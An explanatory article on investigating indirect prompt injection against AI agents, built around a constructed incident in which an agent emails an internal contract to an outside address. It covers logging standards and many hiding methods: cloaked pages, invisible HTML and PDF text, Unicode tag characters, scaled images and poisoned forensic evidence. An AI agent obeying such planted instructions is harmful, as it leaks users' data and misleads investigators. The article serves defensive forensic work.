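# Tracing an AI agent's harmful actions back to injected instructions

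## What is being traced, and why it is hard

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model take actions such as searching a mailbox, opening files, fetching web pages, running code or sending messages. Much of the text the model processes while working on a user's request comes from people other than the user. Indirect prompt injection happens when someone places instructions in that text and the agent follows them, although its user never gave them. To trace an injection, an investigator starts from a harmful or unexplained action, called the anomalous event, and works backward to the email, page, file or tool description that carried the instruction.

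The idea comes from Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead plant text where an application was likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated this on mock applications with email, search and memory tools, and on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Attackers have since tried it. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security vendor Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that another vendor, Barracuda, had found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Both findings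 concern attempts, and an agent that encounters a planted instruction does not always obey it.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that agents run, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the example. The software around the model assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or fetching a page. If the model requests a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

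The model's context is everything it receives in one of these rounds. In Codex, the context opens with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and the developer's instructions. The user's request comes next, followed by each tool call and its result. Each tool definition includes a plain-language description. Users can connect tools from outside servers, so strangers write some of these descriptions, and their text enters the context before the user's request.

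Each new prompt begins with the whole previous prompt, unless the software has since condensed the history. Anything that arrived in rounds 1 to 39 could therefore have caused an action in round 40.

### A constructed incident

In a hypothetical incident, an employee asks her company's AI agent for a briefing on a supplier. While preparing it, the agent emails an internal contract to an address outside the company. A simplified log of the incident has seven entries.

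| Entry | What happened | What entered the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session opens | Tool descriptions, among them t1, for a third-party mail tool |
| 2 | The employee asks for a briefing on the supplier | Her request |
| 3 | The agent searches the mailbox | e1, an internal email; e2 and e3, emails from outside |
| 4 | The agent opens a file | d1, an internal contract |
| 5 | The agent fetches the supplier's web page | w1, the text of the page |
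| 6 | The agent emails d1 to an outside address | A delivery confirmation |
| 7 | The agent returns the briefing | Nothing further |

Entry 6 is the anomalous event. Its cause was e2, an instruction to send the contract to the records address on the supplier's page. The email did not contain that address. The page listed it among what look like ordinary contact details, and w1 contained no instructions for the agent.

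The obvious first step, searching the log for the address the contract was sent to, finds w1 but misses e2. An investigator who stops there will blame the supplier's page and perhaps block it, while e2 stays in the mailbox and comes up again the next time anyone asks about this supplier. Greshake and colleagues described a related attack, in which a short first instruction sends the model to a second source for a longer one. Here the second source, w1, holds only a fact, so a scan of it for suspicious commands would find none.

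### Which item, when, and who

The investigator has to answer three questions about entry 6: which item carried the instruction, when that item entered the context, and who put the instruction in the item. Evidence that is enough to answer one of these questions is often not enough to answer another.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term injection source for the item and injection point for the log entry at which its content first entered the agent's context. In the paper's test data, every source has its own entry, so a method that finds the right entry has also found the right item. In the supplier incident, however, the injection point is entry 3, which brought in three emails at once, two of them from outside. Someone who knows only the injection point still has to work out which email contained the injected instructions.

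Knowing the injection point also bounds the damage, because the instruction could not have affected anything the agent did before that entry. The agent's later actions need review, including those nobody has complained about. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. An instruction on the release page causes the agent to register an attacker's access key and, at the end, to clear its working memory. An auditor who notices only the cleared memory and traces back from it finds the registered key, which gives the attacker access until someone revokes it. The attack chain is the ordered sequence of calls that the instruction caused, excluding the legitimate calls between them.

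The agent's log contains little evidence of who planted the instruction. Email e2 has a sender line, but senders can forge those or write from a stolen account, and whoever wrote e2 need not be the person who put the address on w1. The author's purpose can also be unclear. If a clerk at the supplier had written the sentence in e2 as a routine request for paperwork, meant for a human reader, there would be no attacker, but the agent would still have followed an instruction its user never gave, and the trace would lead to the same email.

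### Why no pointer leads back

Agent software records some links between steps. In the sample record that Bolin prints, an identifier ties each tool result to the call that produced it. No similar identifier ties a call to the passage that prompted it. The software cannot simply add one, because it passes the model one long text and receives a request for an action, with no information about which passage prompted the request.

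A more basic difficulty than record-keeping is that a language model does not separate instructions from other text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as an instruction. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

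Developers label each part of a context by role, such as user or tool output, and train models to give some roles more weight than others. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the source of a passage more from how it sounds than from its label, so a model can give a command in a web page the same authority as one from the user. When this happens, the label in the log is accurate but a poor guide to how the model treated the text.

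There is some evidence that the missing pointer could be read from the model's internal activations. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used probes, small classifiers that take these activations as input, and found that they could still distinguish instructions from data after changes in content and format. But the signal a probe detects may not be the one that drives the next action. When the researchers edited the model's internal state just before an action or at the injected passage, attacks succeeded less often, while edits at random positions had little effect. An investigator would also need access to the activations, which an ordinary agent log does not contain and which a company renting a model from a provider will not usually have.

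So the investigator falls back on comparing texts, which can miss paraphrases. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes a research agent that reads a web page with a hidden instruction to work a confidential patient note into its memo in fresh wording. The agent complies, and a search for exact strings finds no match between the page and the memo. Tracing is harder under control influence, where content changes what the agent does but contributes no text to the resulting action. For example, a planted "policy" email leads an agent to forward customers' messages to an attacker, and no sentence of the policy appears in what the agent forwards. e2 influences entry 6 in the same way, since the outgoing message contains the contract and an address from w1 but nothing from e2. Taint tracking, which marks untrusted data and follows the mark to whatever the data influences, has to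 handle both control influence and copied text.

A plain log doesn't establish what caused an agent's action, even when the order of events suggests a cause. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, gives the example of an auditor who sees in such a log that the agent retrieved a web page and later called an email tool. The auditor can't tell whether the recipient, subject or body came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

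Order in time is a weak clue too, because the agent usually carries on with its real task, so neighbouring log entries may belong to different tasks. In the repository example of Yao and colleagues, the agent makes the four calls of the attack chain between the download and upload steps that the user wanted. Two of the four, one that fetches received emails and one that clears the memory, take no parameters, so an investigator cannot link them to the other steps through shared data. A single call can even serve both tasks. In the supplier incident, the agent had good reason to fetch the supplier's page for the briefing, and e2 gave it another, so an investigator cannot tell from the log whether entry 5 belongs to the attack chain.

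Memory can stretch the gap between an injection and its effect to days. Greshake and colleagues had a mock assistant store part of an injected instruction in its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, and then the instruction took effect again. Cai and colleagues give an example in which an agent stores a document on day 1 and its contents appear in a report on day 4. In such cases, the log of the later session starts with an apparently harmless lookup in the agent's own notes.

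Yao and colleagues measured how much these obstacles hinder someone who hands the logs to an AI. They mixed 100 attacks, averaging four malicious calls each, with 1,800 ordinary user requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. They then had two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenClaw, trace each attack from its anomalous event.

| Agent reading the raw logs | Recognised the injection | Found the injection point | Share of malicious calls recovered | Share of reported calls that were malicious |
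|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 93% | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| OpenClaw | 89% | 69% | 45% | 50% |

Both agents were much better at detecting an injection than at locating it, and about half of the calls they reported as malicious were legitimate. The team that reported these figures was also presenting a competing method. All the methods compared ran on deepseek-v4-flash, and a stronger model might well do better on the same logs.

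### Other explanations for the same action

An agent can depart from the user's request without any injection. Yao and colleagues examined 100 logs that contained no injection and found, on manual review, that at least 25 of the 394 steps they could evaluate (about 6%) departed from what the user had asked. They call an incident an injection only if the chain of deviating steps leads back to outside content. Otherwise, they consider a misunderstanding or an execution error more likely.

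Test suites mix these causes as well. Cai and colleagues sorted the 144 cases of ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tool use, and counted 79 that resembled injection, 34 that turned on an ambiguous request and 31 in which the instruction was direct. They kept only the 79 for their study of tracing, since the others have no hidden source to find. (The proportions reflect how the benchmark's designers chose their cases and give no estimate of how often each cause occurs in practice.)

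*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into three kinds, and one incident can involve all three. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters, including prompt injections. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, such as misreading a request. In the paper's example, an injected page causes an agent to leak private data. The page is a contextual factor, but the developer's failure to filter inputs is a system factor, so finding an injection does not clear the developer of responsibility.

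Entry 6 of the supplier incident could have had other causes. If the employee had asked the agent to brief her and "share the contract as usual", a misunderstood request would be a good explanation. If nothing in the context had mentioned sending anything, the investigator would suspect model error. A malicious employee might also have told the agent to send the contract and then reported an attack. The wording of entry 2 helps considerably in distinguishing these cases, but it is not conclusive. Greshake and colleagues note that attackers can trick users into pasting a planted instruction into their own prompt, and the log would then record the instruction as the user's.

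In the constructed case, entry 2 asks only for a briefing, and e2 contains an instruction that matches what the agent did. That makes e2 the most likely cause, but agents often read planted instructions and ignore them. To show that e2 mattered, the investigator has to find out whether the agent would have sent the contract without it. Ablation tests this by removing or neutralising one part of the context and checking whether the action still occurs.

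## The records an investigation starts from

To run an ablation, an investigator needs the context the model had when it acted. That context is available only if the agent's operator chose to record it before anything went wrong. The supplier incident is easier to investigate than many real cases because its log contains the text of every email, file and page.

### The minimum record

The table lists the six records an investigator needs to find the source of an injection, and the questions that can't be answered without each one. A content hash is a short string that software computes from a text. Changing even one character of the text changes the hash.

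| Record | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| The full context of each model call, or the means to rebuild it | Did the instruction reach the model before the action, and in what words? |
| An identifier and content hash for every retrieved item | Which item did the text come from, and is the copy in hand the one the agent received? |
| Tool calls with their arguments and results | What exactly did the agent do, and at which entry did the content first appear? |
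| The tool definitions in force | Did the instruction sit in a tool's description? |
| Memory reads and writes | Did the instruction enter in an earlier session, and in which one? |
| Model and software versions | Would the same context lead the same system to the same action again? |

The full context overlaps with several other rows, but it may not show which mailbox item a paragraph came from or what day the agent wrote a note it is reading. It also doesn't include the model version, and an investigator who repeats the run on a newer model is testing that model instead of the one that processed the original context.

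Each prompt mostly repeats the one before it, so the operator can store each new piece once, in order, and rebuild the full prompts later. This works only if the log also marks where the software condensed or dropped part of the history.

Some tracing methods need more than this minimum. Yao and colleagues' method also uses the agent's reasoning records, the text in which the model explains its next step, to extract which earlier result led to which call. These records are useful where they exist, but the model writes them and may leave out the real cause. Yao and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot alter the logs, which any investigation from records has to assume or check.

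*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of record by the audit questions they can be used to answer. It rates ordinary logs as partly showing where a risk entered, whether it persisted and what damage it did, but not how the risk developed during the run, whether it spread to other agents or why the agent acted. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments of broad categories, and only the format they propose gets the top rating on every question.

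### What the OpenTelemetry conventions ask for

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, so that one tool can read what another produces. A span is the record of a single operation, such as one model call or one tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields these spans can have and how strictly each is required.

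| Field | Requirement level |
|---|---|
| Name of the operation | Required |
| Model requested | Required if available |
| Model that responded, token counts | Recommended |
| Name, description and call identifier of a tool that ran | Recommended, the last two if available |
| Messages sent to the model and returned by it | Opt-in |
| System instructions | Opt-in |
| Definitions of all available tools | Opt-in |
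| Arguments and results of tool calls | Opt-in |
| Documents retrieved | Opt-in |

The conventions have fields for most of the minimum record, but they state that software "SHOULD NOT" capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default, and those are the fields that hold the evidence. They are off by default because this content is often sensitive and large, storing it costs money, and regulations may restrict who can see it. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a walkthrough that uses the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, an operator gets metadata by default, such as model names, token counts and durations. Turning on content capture adds the prompts, tool schemas, tool arguments and tool results.

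Even with the optional fields on, the records can be incomplete. The entry for a retrieved document needs only an identifier and a relevance score, so it can show that the agent received document 123 without including any of its text. Software may also let users filter or truncate messages. The recommended tool description is part of the record of a tool that ran, but a model reads the descriptions of all its tools. If the injected instruction was in the description of a tool the agent never called, only the optional list of tool definitions would contain it.

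For production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span. An operator can then give engineers the timings while restricting who can read the messages. The content can also survive sampling, the common practice of keeping only a fraction of spans, because under the conventions, software that supports an upload step should run it whether or not the span is kept. But the upload step may modify the content, for example to remove personal data, so the stored text may no longer be exactly what the model received. The conventions also don't yet define a standard format for the reference, so an investigator has to learn how each system writes it.

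OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a later list of the fields, includes the agent's version but has no field for a content hash or for memory reads and writes. The project has moved all of these fields to a separate repository, which may have newer ones. A draft code contribution by nagkumar91 (2026) would record memory operations, including the memory's identifier and the query that found it, but recording the content would again be opt-in. The software vendor TrueFoundry describes the new repository's conventions as still in development, so an operator can't assume that two products claiming to follow them record the same data.

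### What coding agents keep

Coding agents often keep a separate and much fuller record on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, writes anything that passes through a tool to a transcript on disk, including file contents, command output and pasted text. *Claude Code Transcript Format*, an unofficial description, lists the fields on each line, including a timestamp, the session, the software version, and identifiers for the message and the one before it. Each tool result also has the identifier of the call that produced it.

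Anthropic's statement about what the transcript contains covers roughly the core of the minimum record an investigator needs, which is the tool calls, their results and their order. It doesn't cover tool descriptions, because they reach the model without passing through a tool.

By default, Anthropic's program deletes transcripts after 30 days, with exceptions such as sessions from its desktop app. Users can shorten the period to one day or stop the program from writing transcripts at all. The cleanup doesn't delete the agent's memory files, so an instruction that got into memory can remain after the transcript of the session it arrived in is deleted. An investigator who finds the instruction two months later may have no record of where it came from. Keeping every transcript takes fairly little disk space for a single user. Willison (2025), a developer who wanted to keep his, had 379 MB of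 them.

The files are also unencrypted, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them. An agent that runs commands as the user may have the same access to the files as the user, which weakens the assumption that the attacker cannot alter the logs. An organisation that expects to investigate incidents needs a copy on another machine that the agent can't write to.

Telemetry, the monitoring data that a program exports to a central server, can supply that copy, but only if the operator configures it to include content. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code exports nothing to the operator's server until someone enables telemetry, and the settings that add prompts and tool details are off by default. A guide from the monitoring vendor LangWatch describes four separate switches, for prompt text, tool call inputs, tool call outputs, and the complete request and response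 of every model call. The last switch provides the data closest to the full context in the minimum record.

The switch for recording tool outputs leaves gaps that matter for injection. According to Anthropic's current documentation, only versions from 2.1.283 onward record the results of web fetches, web searches and outside tool servers this way. Earlier versions therefore missed the sources through which strangers' text most often enters. The telemetry still includes no output when the agent reads a PDF or an image, or when a call fails with an error. The program cuts long outputs at 60 KB by default, but it marks the cut and records the original length, so the investigator knows that text is missing.

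Other coding agents export similar data. OpenTelemetry lists OpenAI's Codex alongside Claude Code and VS Code Copilot, and Codex emits log events for API requests, tool calls and sessions. An investigator should ask for both the local transcripts and the central telemetry, since either may contain records the other lacks.

### Stored copies and live links

A log that records only a page's address does not preserve the text the agent read, and an investigator who opens the address later may see something different. The owner may have edited the page, or the attacker may have removed the instruction after it worked. Some servers send different text to a program than to a person's browser, and many pages vary with the visitor's login or location. Emails and shared documents pose the same problem, since people delete emails and edit documents.

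An investigator who opens a web page in a browser may see nothing wrong with it, even if the page has not changed since the agent read it. The agent's software usually converts a page to plain text before the model receives it, and the conversion can keep text that a browser hides from human readers.

A live link can still help if the investigator finds the instruction on the page. The page is then a strong candidate for the source, though someone could have added the text after the incident. Not finding the instruction proves very little, because someone could have removed it since. A stored copy of what entered the context avoids both problems because it preserves the text the agent received.

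An investigator can't recover a lost text from a content hash, but can use the hash to check a surviving copy. If a backup of the mail server contains an email whose text has the same hash as the one in the log, the investigator can treat the backup as the text the agent received. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the hash changes whether someone deleted an instruction or a page footer merely shows a new date. If the software hashed the plain text that entered the context, the investigator has to convert the original web page in the same way before comparing hashes.

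Hashes also help investigators find other victims. If the same text reached a colleague's agent, searching the logs for its hash will find that session without anyone reading the colleague's mail. If the attacker varies a word in each copy, the hashes won't match, and the investigator has to compare the texts instead. Investigators can also compare hashes of tool definitions to see whether a description changed between two sessions.

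Some links do identify fixed content. In a code repository, a commit identifier names one exact state of the files, whereas a branch name refers to whatever the branch contains now. The unofficial description of Claude Code's transcripts lists the branch as a field on every line but doesn't list the commit. The transcript still has the text of files the agent read, but for other files the branch name leads only to the current contents, which may have changed since the session.

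Stored copies can expose internal documents. In the supplier incident, a complete log contains the internal contract d1, so anyone who can read the log can read the contract. This is a good reason to store content separately with tighter access, rather than to leave it out.

### The supplier incident with metadata only

Suppose the company's agent had recorded no content at all. Its log of the incident would look something like this.

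| Entry | What the log shows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A session identifier and the agent's version | The tool descriptions |
| 2 | A model call, with token counts | The employee's request |
| 3 | A mailbox search ran | The query, e1, e2 and e3 |
| 4 | A file tool ran | The name and text of d1 |
| 5 | A web fetch ran | The address and text of w1 |
| 6 | The mail tool ran, perhaps with its description t1 | The recipient and the attachment |
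| 7 | A final model call, with token counts | The briefing |

The investigator could establish the order of events and which model was running. Token counts would also give the rough size of each result. If the input grew by 900 tokens after entry 3, the search returned about 900 tokens, including the surrounding formatting, which could be three harmless emails.

Nothing in this log shows that entry 6 was harmful. Someone would have to notice the outgoing message by other means, most likely through the company's mail server, which keeps its own record of recipients. The investigator could then search the supplier's website for the recipient's address, and would find it if the page hadn't changed. This is the mistake described earlier, and here the log can't correct it. The log can't show that e2 ever reached the agent, and it can't rule out a misread request, because the request is missing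 too.

A log might record tool arguments but not results, since Claude Code has separate switches for the two. Such a log would show the mailbox query, the file name, the page address and the recipient. The investigator could repeat the query and would probably find e2 if nobody had deleted it. But the repeated search might return different emails from the original one, and if the tool passes on only the first few matches, e2 may not have been among them when the agent searched.

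Once the log includes results, the text of e2 appears at entry 3, and the investigator can compare its instruction with the recipient and attachment at entry 6. The wording of t1 shows whether the mail tool's description asked for anything unusual, and a complete memory log with no reads in this session rules out a stored note as the source of the instruction. The investigator can then use the model version and the stored context to run the agent again without e2.

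## Recovering the text the model received

An email or web page passes through several programs before it reaches a model, and each program can add, drop or rearrange text. Suppose that in the supplier incident, the sentence in e2 asking for the contract is in type too small to see. The employee opens e2, reads an ordinary note about delivery dates and tells the investigator that the email is harmless. If the log has the text of entry 3, the investigator can see that the employee and the agent read different text. If it doesn't, the investigator has to rebuild the agent's version by running the original email through the same programs.

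The software first fetches the item, then parses the file or uses optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text from an image. It converts the result to plain text, which it may split into passages, shorten, or have a second model summarise. It then adds the remaining text to the model's context.

### Pages that serve agents different content

A web server can send one page to browsers and another to AI agents from the same address, a practice known as cloaking. Each request normally includes a user agent, a line of text naming the program that sent it, which the server can use to decide which page to send.

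The tests in SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) used the user agent alone to recognize AI tools. SPLX, a security company, put five fictional résumés online and had the server send AI tools an embellished version of one. OpenAI's Atlas browser ranked that candidate first, with 88 points out of 100. When the researchers gave the same model the résumés that human visitors saw, it ranked her last, with 26.

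*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) lists other signs that servers can use to recognise an agent: traces of browser automation software, network addresses that belong to data centres, and unnatural mouse movements. Zychlinski built a documentation page that showed only agents a demand for a secret key stored on the user's machine. The attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with each of the three models he tried, though this was a small test. The server sends the harmless page to people, known crawlers and any visitor it can't identify, so an investigator who opens the address in a browser will probably get the harmless page.

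The two versions can differ without an attack. Scrunch (2026), a vendor of software that produces separate page versions for AI agents, says very large companies already use its software. King (2026), in *Quick Tip*, argues for showing language models different content, to stop competitors from copying a site's material through ChatGPT. He also says ChatGPT's crawlers don't render pages. A program that doesn't render pages misses any text that a script adds after the page loads, even if the server sends every visitor the same page.

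### Text that people don't see

Web pages and many emails use HTML, which mixes text with instructions for displaying it. These instructions can make text tiny, transparent or the colour of the background, and a converter that ignores them will keep text that a reader can't see. In July 2025, researchers at 0din showed that Google's Gemini would follow text hidden this way when it summarised an email. The recipient saw only a false security alert in the summary. Tom's Hardware quoted 0din as saying that the technique still worked even though Google had already published mitigations for similar attacks.

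HTML comments, which developers use for notes, don't appear on the rendered page. In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added one to a Skill, a file that tells an agent how to do a task, and asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, to format some code. Both models proposed sensitive actions from the comment, such as reading credential files, and neither did so with the original Skill. A short system prompt telling the models to treat Skills as untrusted stopped this. The paper gives a single yes-or-no result for each model and condition, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

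People also rarely check metadata, such as page titles, link-preview descriptions and document properties. Crosley's *Silent Egress* describes a February 2026 experiment in which an instruction in a page's title caused an agent to send out the user's API key, a secret that gives access to an online service.

PDF files allow larger differences because they store the drawing of a character separately from the character that software extracts, which helps with search and screen readers. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that a page can display "SAFE" while an extractor returns "FRAUD". A filter that looks for hidden text would miss this substitution because all of the page's text is visible. PDFs can also contain ordinary hidden text. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists invisible layers, transparent text and text placed beyond the edge of the page, and its tests confirmed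 that text beyond the edge reached ChatGPT.

Liu and Ming built 25 kinds of mismatch and tested them on 16 PDF-processing programs and seven commercial AI services. Each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them. The result depended mainly on the software that prepared the document, so the same model could receive different text through a web chat than through an API. One web chat product apparently read short PDFs as page images and longer ones as extracted text. An investigator who tests such a product with a single page cut from a long PDF could therefore fail to reproduce what happened.

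Office documents have the same problem. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined ten widely used text extractors and found 31 places in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files where at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of them, the extractor returned content hidden from the reader, such as hidden rows. In the other 12, it dropped visible content, so a sentence like "do not send this outside the company" could be on the page but missing from the model's context.

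Li also found that extractors often ignore display rules. In one example, a budget cell stores 1,000,000, but its number format makes Excel display the total in thousands, so a person sees $1,000. This kind of file misled all four chat assistants Li tested, and three of four coding agents, in at least nine of ten trials. The file contains no instruction, so a model that acts on the larger figure has neither made an error of its own nor followed an injection. An investigator who doesn't compare the extracted text with what a person sees could easily blame the model.

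Innocent hidden text is common too. According to Columbia Journalism Review, some news sites send the whole article to the browser and hide it from people who haven't paid, so AI browsers can still read it.

### Invisible characters

Text can also contain characters that most software doesn't display. Unicode, the standard computers use for text, gives each character a number called a code point, written in hexadecimal (base 16) after "U+". One block of these undisplayed characters, the tag characters, mirrors ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation.

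To decode a tag character, an investigator subtracts E0000 (hexadecimal) from its code point. Suppose a file appears on screen as "OK", but a listing of its code points shows four: U+004F, U+004B, U+E0048 and U+E0069. The first two are the visible "O" and "K". Subtracting E0000 from the other two leaves 48 and 69, the code points of "H" and "i", so the file also contains the word "Hi".

In January 2024, Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT would follow instructions written in tag characters. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post from the same month by security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes the discovery and offers a decoder. OpenAI has since fixed the problem in ChatGPT, and many other products now strip tag characters from the model's input and output, according to Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*.

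Protection against invisible text still varies between products and versions, so an investigator has to test the version that ran. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports 2025 tests by the security company FireTail in which invisible characters still worked on Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek but not on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. Google told FireTail that it did not consider this a security bug. Yet in Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger describes getting Claude Code to run a command from invisible text in a Skill, with automatic approval of commands turned on. When he retried about a week later, on 10 February 2026, Claude Code detected the characters and refused. He couldn't tell whether Anthropic had made this change on purpose, and the web assistant claude.ai had no such protection for Skills when he checked.

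Finding an invisible instruction doesn't show that the model acted on it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) hid alternative answers inside trivia questions and graded 8,308 responses from five models. With no tools and no hint about the encoding, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code but still no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11%. When the model could run code and the system prompt pointed to the encoding or explained it, the rate reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations. Someone who controls only a web page or an email can't change the system prompt, so the lower rates are closer to what an ordinary injection would achieve. Rehberger's instruction was in a Skill, a file that agents are meant to obey, which may be why it worked better.

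Graves also found that when models with tools followed the hidden text, their responses typically included code to decode it. In an agent's log, that code would appear as a tool call. It would be much better evidence than the characters alone, because it shows that the agent detected and decoded them.

Investigators should look for other invisible characters too. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* describes how variation selectors, which normally adjust how a character looks, and two invisible mathematical operators, U+2062 and U+2064, can also carry hidden data. Many such characters are harmless, since emoji use some of them and languages written from right to left need others. When Rehberger scanned two large collections of Skills, he found mostly emoji and a few test cases for security scanners. His scanner gives its high ratings to unbroken runs of more than ten tag characters and to files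 with more than 100 scattered ones. Even a long run can be innocent. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) discusses tag characters as a way for teachers to mark an assignment without changing its visible wording.

The log can be misleading when the input contains tag characters. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out that normalisation, a standard clean-up that replaces variant forms of a character with one form, does not remove them. Software therefore has to remove them explicitly. If it does so before writing the log, the log contains no trace of the attempt, and if it does so afterwards, the log contains characters that the model never received.

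Lookalike characters can hide text from a search. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look identical but have different code points. If the records address on w1 contained the Cyrillic letter, an investigator who searched the log for the address typed with the Latin letter would find no match. NeuroTaint, a tracing tool by Cai and colleagues, excludes Unicode lookalikes and image-based attacks from its threat model, so investigators who use it have to check for both separately.

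### Images and scanned pages

When software reads a document as page images, the model or OCR program works from the same image a person sees. This avoids most of the mismatches in PDF and Office files, but OCR can misread characters and may pick up text too faint for a person to notice. Li estimates that reading page images costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting text, which helps explain why most products extract the text instead.

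AI products often shrink large images before the model receives them, and an attacker can design an image so that readable text appears only at the smaller size. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this on several Google products and on Genspark, another AI assistant. In a test with Gemini's command-line tool, a harmless-looking image caused the agent to email the user's calendar data to an attacker. The connected tool server's default settings approved every call automatically. Another product, Vertex AI Studio, showed users the full-size image while the model received the small one.

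Trail of Bits advised developers to limit upload size instead of shrinking images, or at least to show users what the model receives. A later talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat, 2025), covered the same problem in other kinds of preprocessing, including changes to audio.

An investigator who has only the uploaded file must shrink it exactly as the product did. Programs use several resizing methods, and software libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits had to work out each product's method before its attack images would work. An investigator who resizes a suspect image with the wrong program may therefore see nothing unusual.

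### Passages, summaries and the prompt

Often only parts of a long document enter the model's context. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injection in systems that search a collection of documents, uses a pipeline that cuts each page into passages of fixed size and retrieves the 3, 5 or 10 that best match the query. An instruction in any other passage never reaches the model. A cut can also split an instruction in two, or separate it from a sentence that made it harmless. To repeat the search, the investigator needs the passage size and a copy of the index from the time of the incident, because documents added since then can change which passages are retrieved. The pipeline can also remove hidden elements and invisible characters, but this step is optional, so two installations of the same software may give the model different text.

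Truncation is easier to check. If the software passes on only the first 20,000 characters of a page, an instruction after that point can't have affected the agent through that fetch. But logging software may also shorten its own copy, so the investigator has to know which program truncated the text.

Summaries are harder to recover. In the example of the confidential patient note, the research agent first summarised each page, and the hidden instruction survived in different words. If an agent passes on only the summary, the model that takes the action never receives the original page. The investigator then has to examine both the model call that received the original instruction and the one that received the paraphrase. Running the summariser again may produce different wording, so only a stored copy shows exactly what the second model received.

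The software usually joins the text to other material when adding it to the context. The employee opens each email separately and sees its sender at the top, but at entry 3 the agent received e1, e2 and e3 in a single tool result. If the software marks the boundaries poorly, the last sentence of e2 can look like the first sentence of e3, and the investigator may blame the wrong email.

### The recovery procedure

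An investigator who has the original item can recover the model's version in four steps.

1. Preserve the original and compute its hash. For e2, this means exporting the raw message from the mail server, because copying the visible text would lose the hidden part. All later work uses a copy.
2. Run the same version of the same parser, with the same settings. A coding agent often writes a short script to read an Office file, and its transcript should contain that script. Chat assistants don't document how they extract text. Liu and Ming's test files can help to identify the PDF parser behind such a service, since different parsers return different text, but they identify the parser in use on the day of the test.
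3. List the code points in the output. This exposes invisible characters and lookalikes.
4. Compare the output with a screenshot of the item in the program a person would have used. The investigator looks for text that appears in only one of the two, and for numbers or passages that differ in value or order.

A matching hash in the log would confirm the parser's output. Any cutting, summarising or cleaning after that point needs the same treatment.

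For e2, the parser's output contains the sentence about the contract, but the screenshot doesn't. A clerk writing a routine request for paperwork would have no reason to make it invisible, so the innocent explanation of e2 becomes much less likely.

A person should read the recovered text, even if an AI tool helps with the search, because text that misdirected one agent can misdirect another. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima planted instructions in evidence that AI forensic assistants would collect, telling them to report that they had found no threat. Across four models, the attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending largely on how the analyst worded the request. Asking for a strictly structured answer lowered the rate to between 0 and 12%.

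### When the original has changed or vanished

If the original is unavailable and the agent's log doesn't contain the text, the investigator has to rely on copies that other systems kept. These can come from a public web archive, a cache in the agent's software or the company's network, or the site's own server logs. The table gives the conclusions each source can support.

| What survives | What the investigator can conclude |
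|---|---|
| Any copy that, once converted, matches a hash in the agent's log | The parser produced this text |
| A cached copy of the agent's own fetch, with no hash to check | The agent very probably received this page, if the times agree |
| Archive copies from before and after the fetch, both with the instruction | The page probably contained the instruction when the agent fetched it |
| Archive copies without the instruction | Very little |
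| The site's server log | The agent fetched the page at a certain time and received a certain number of bytes |
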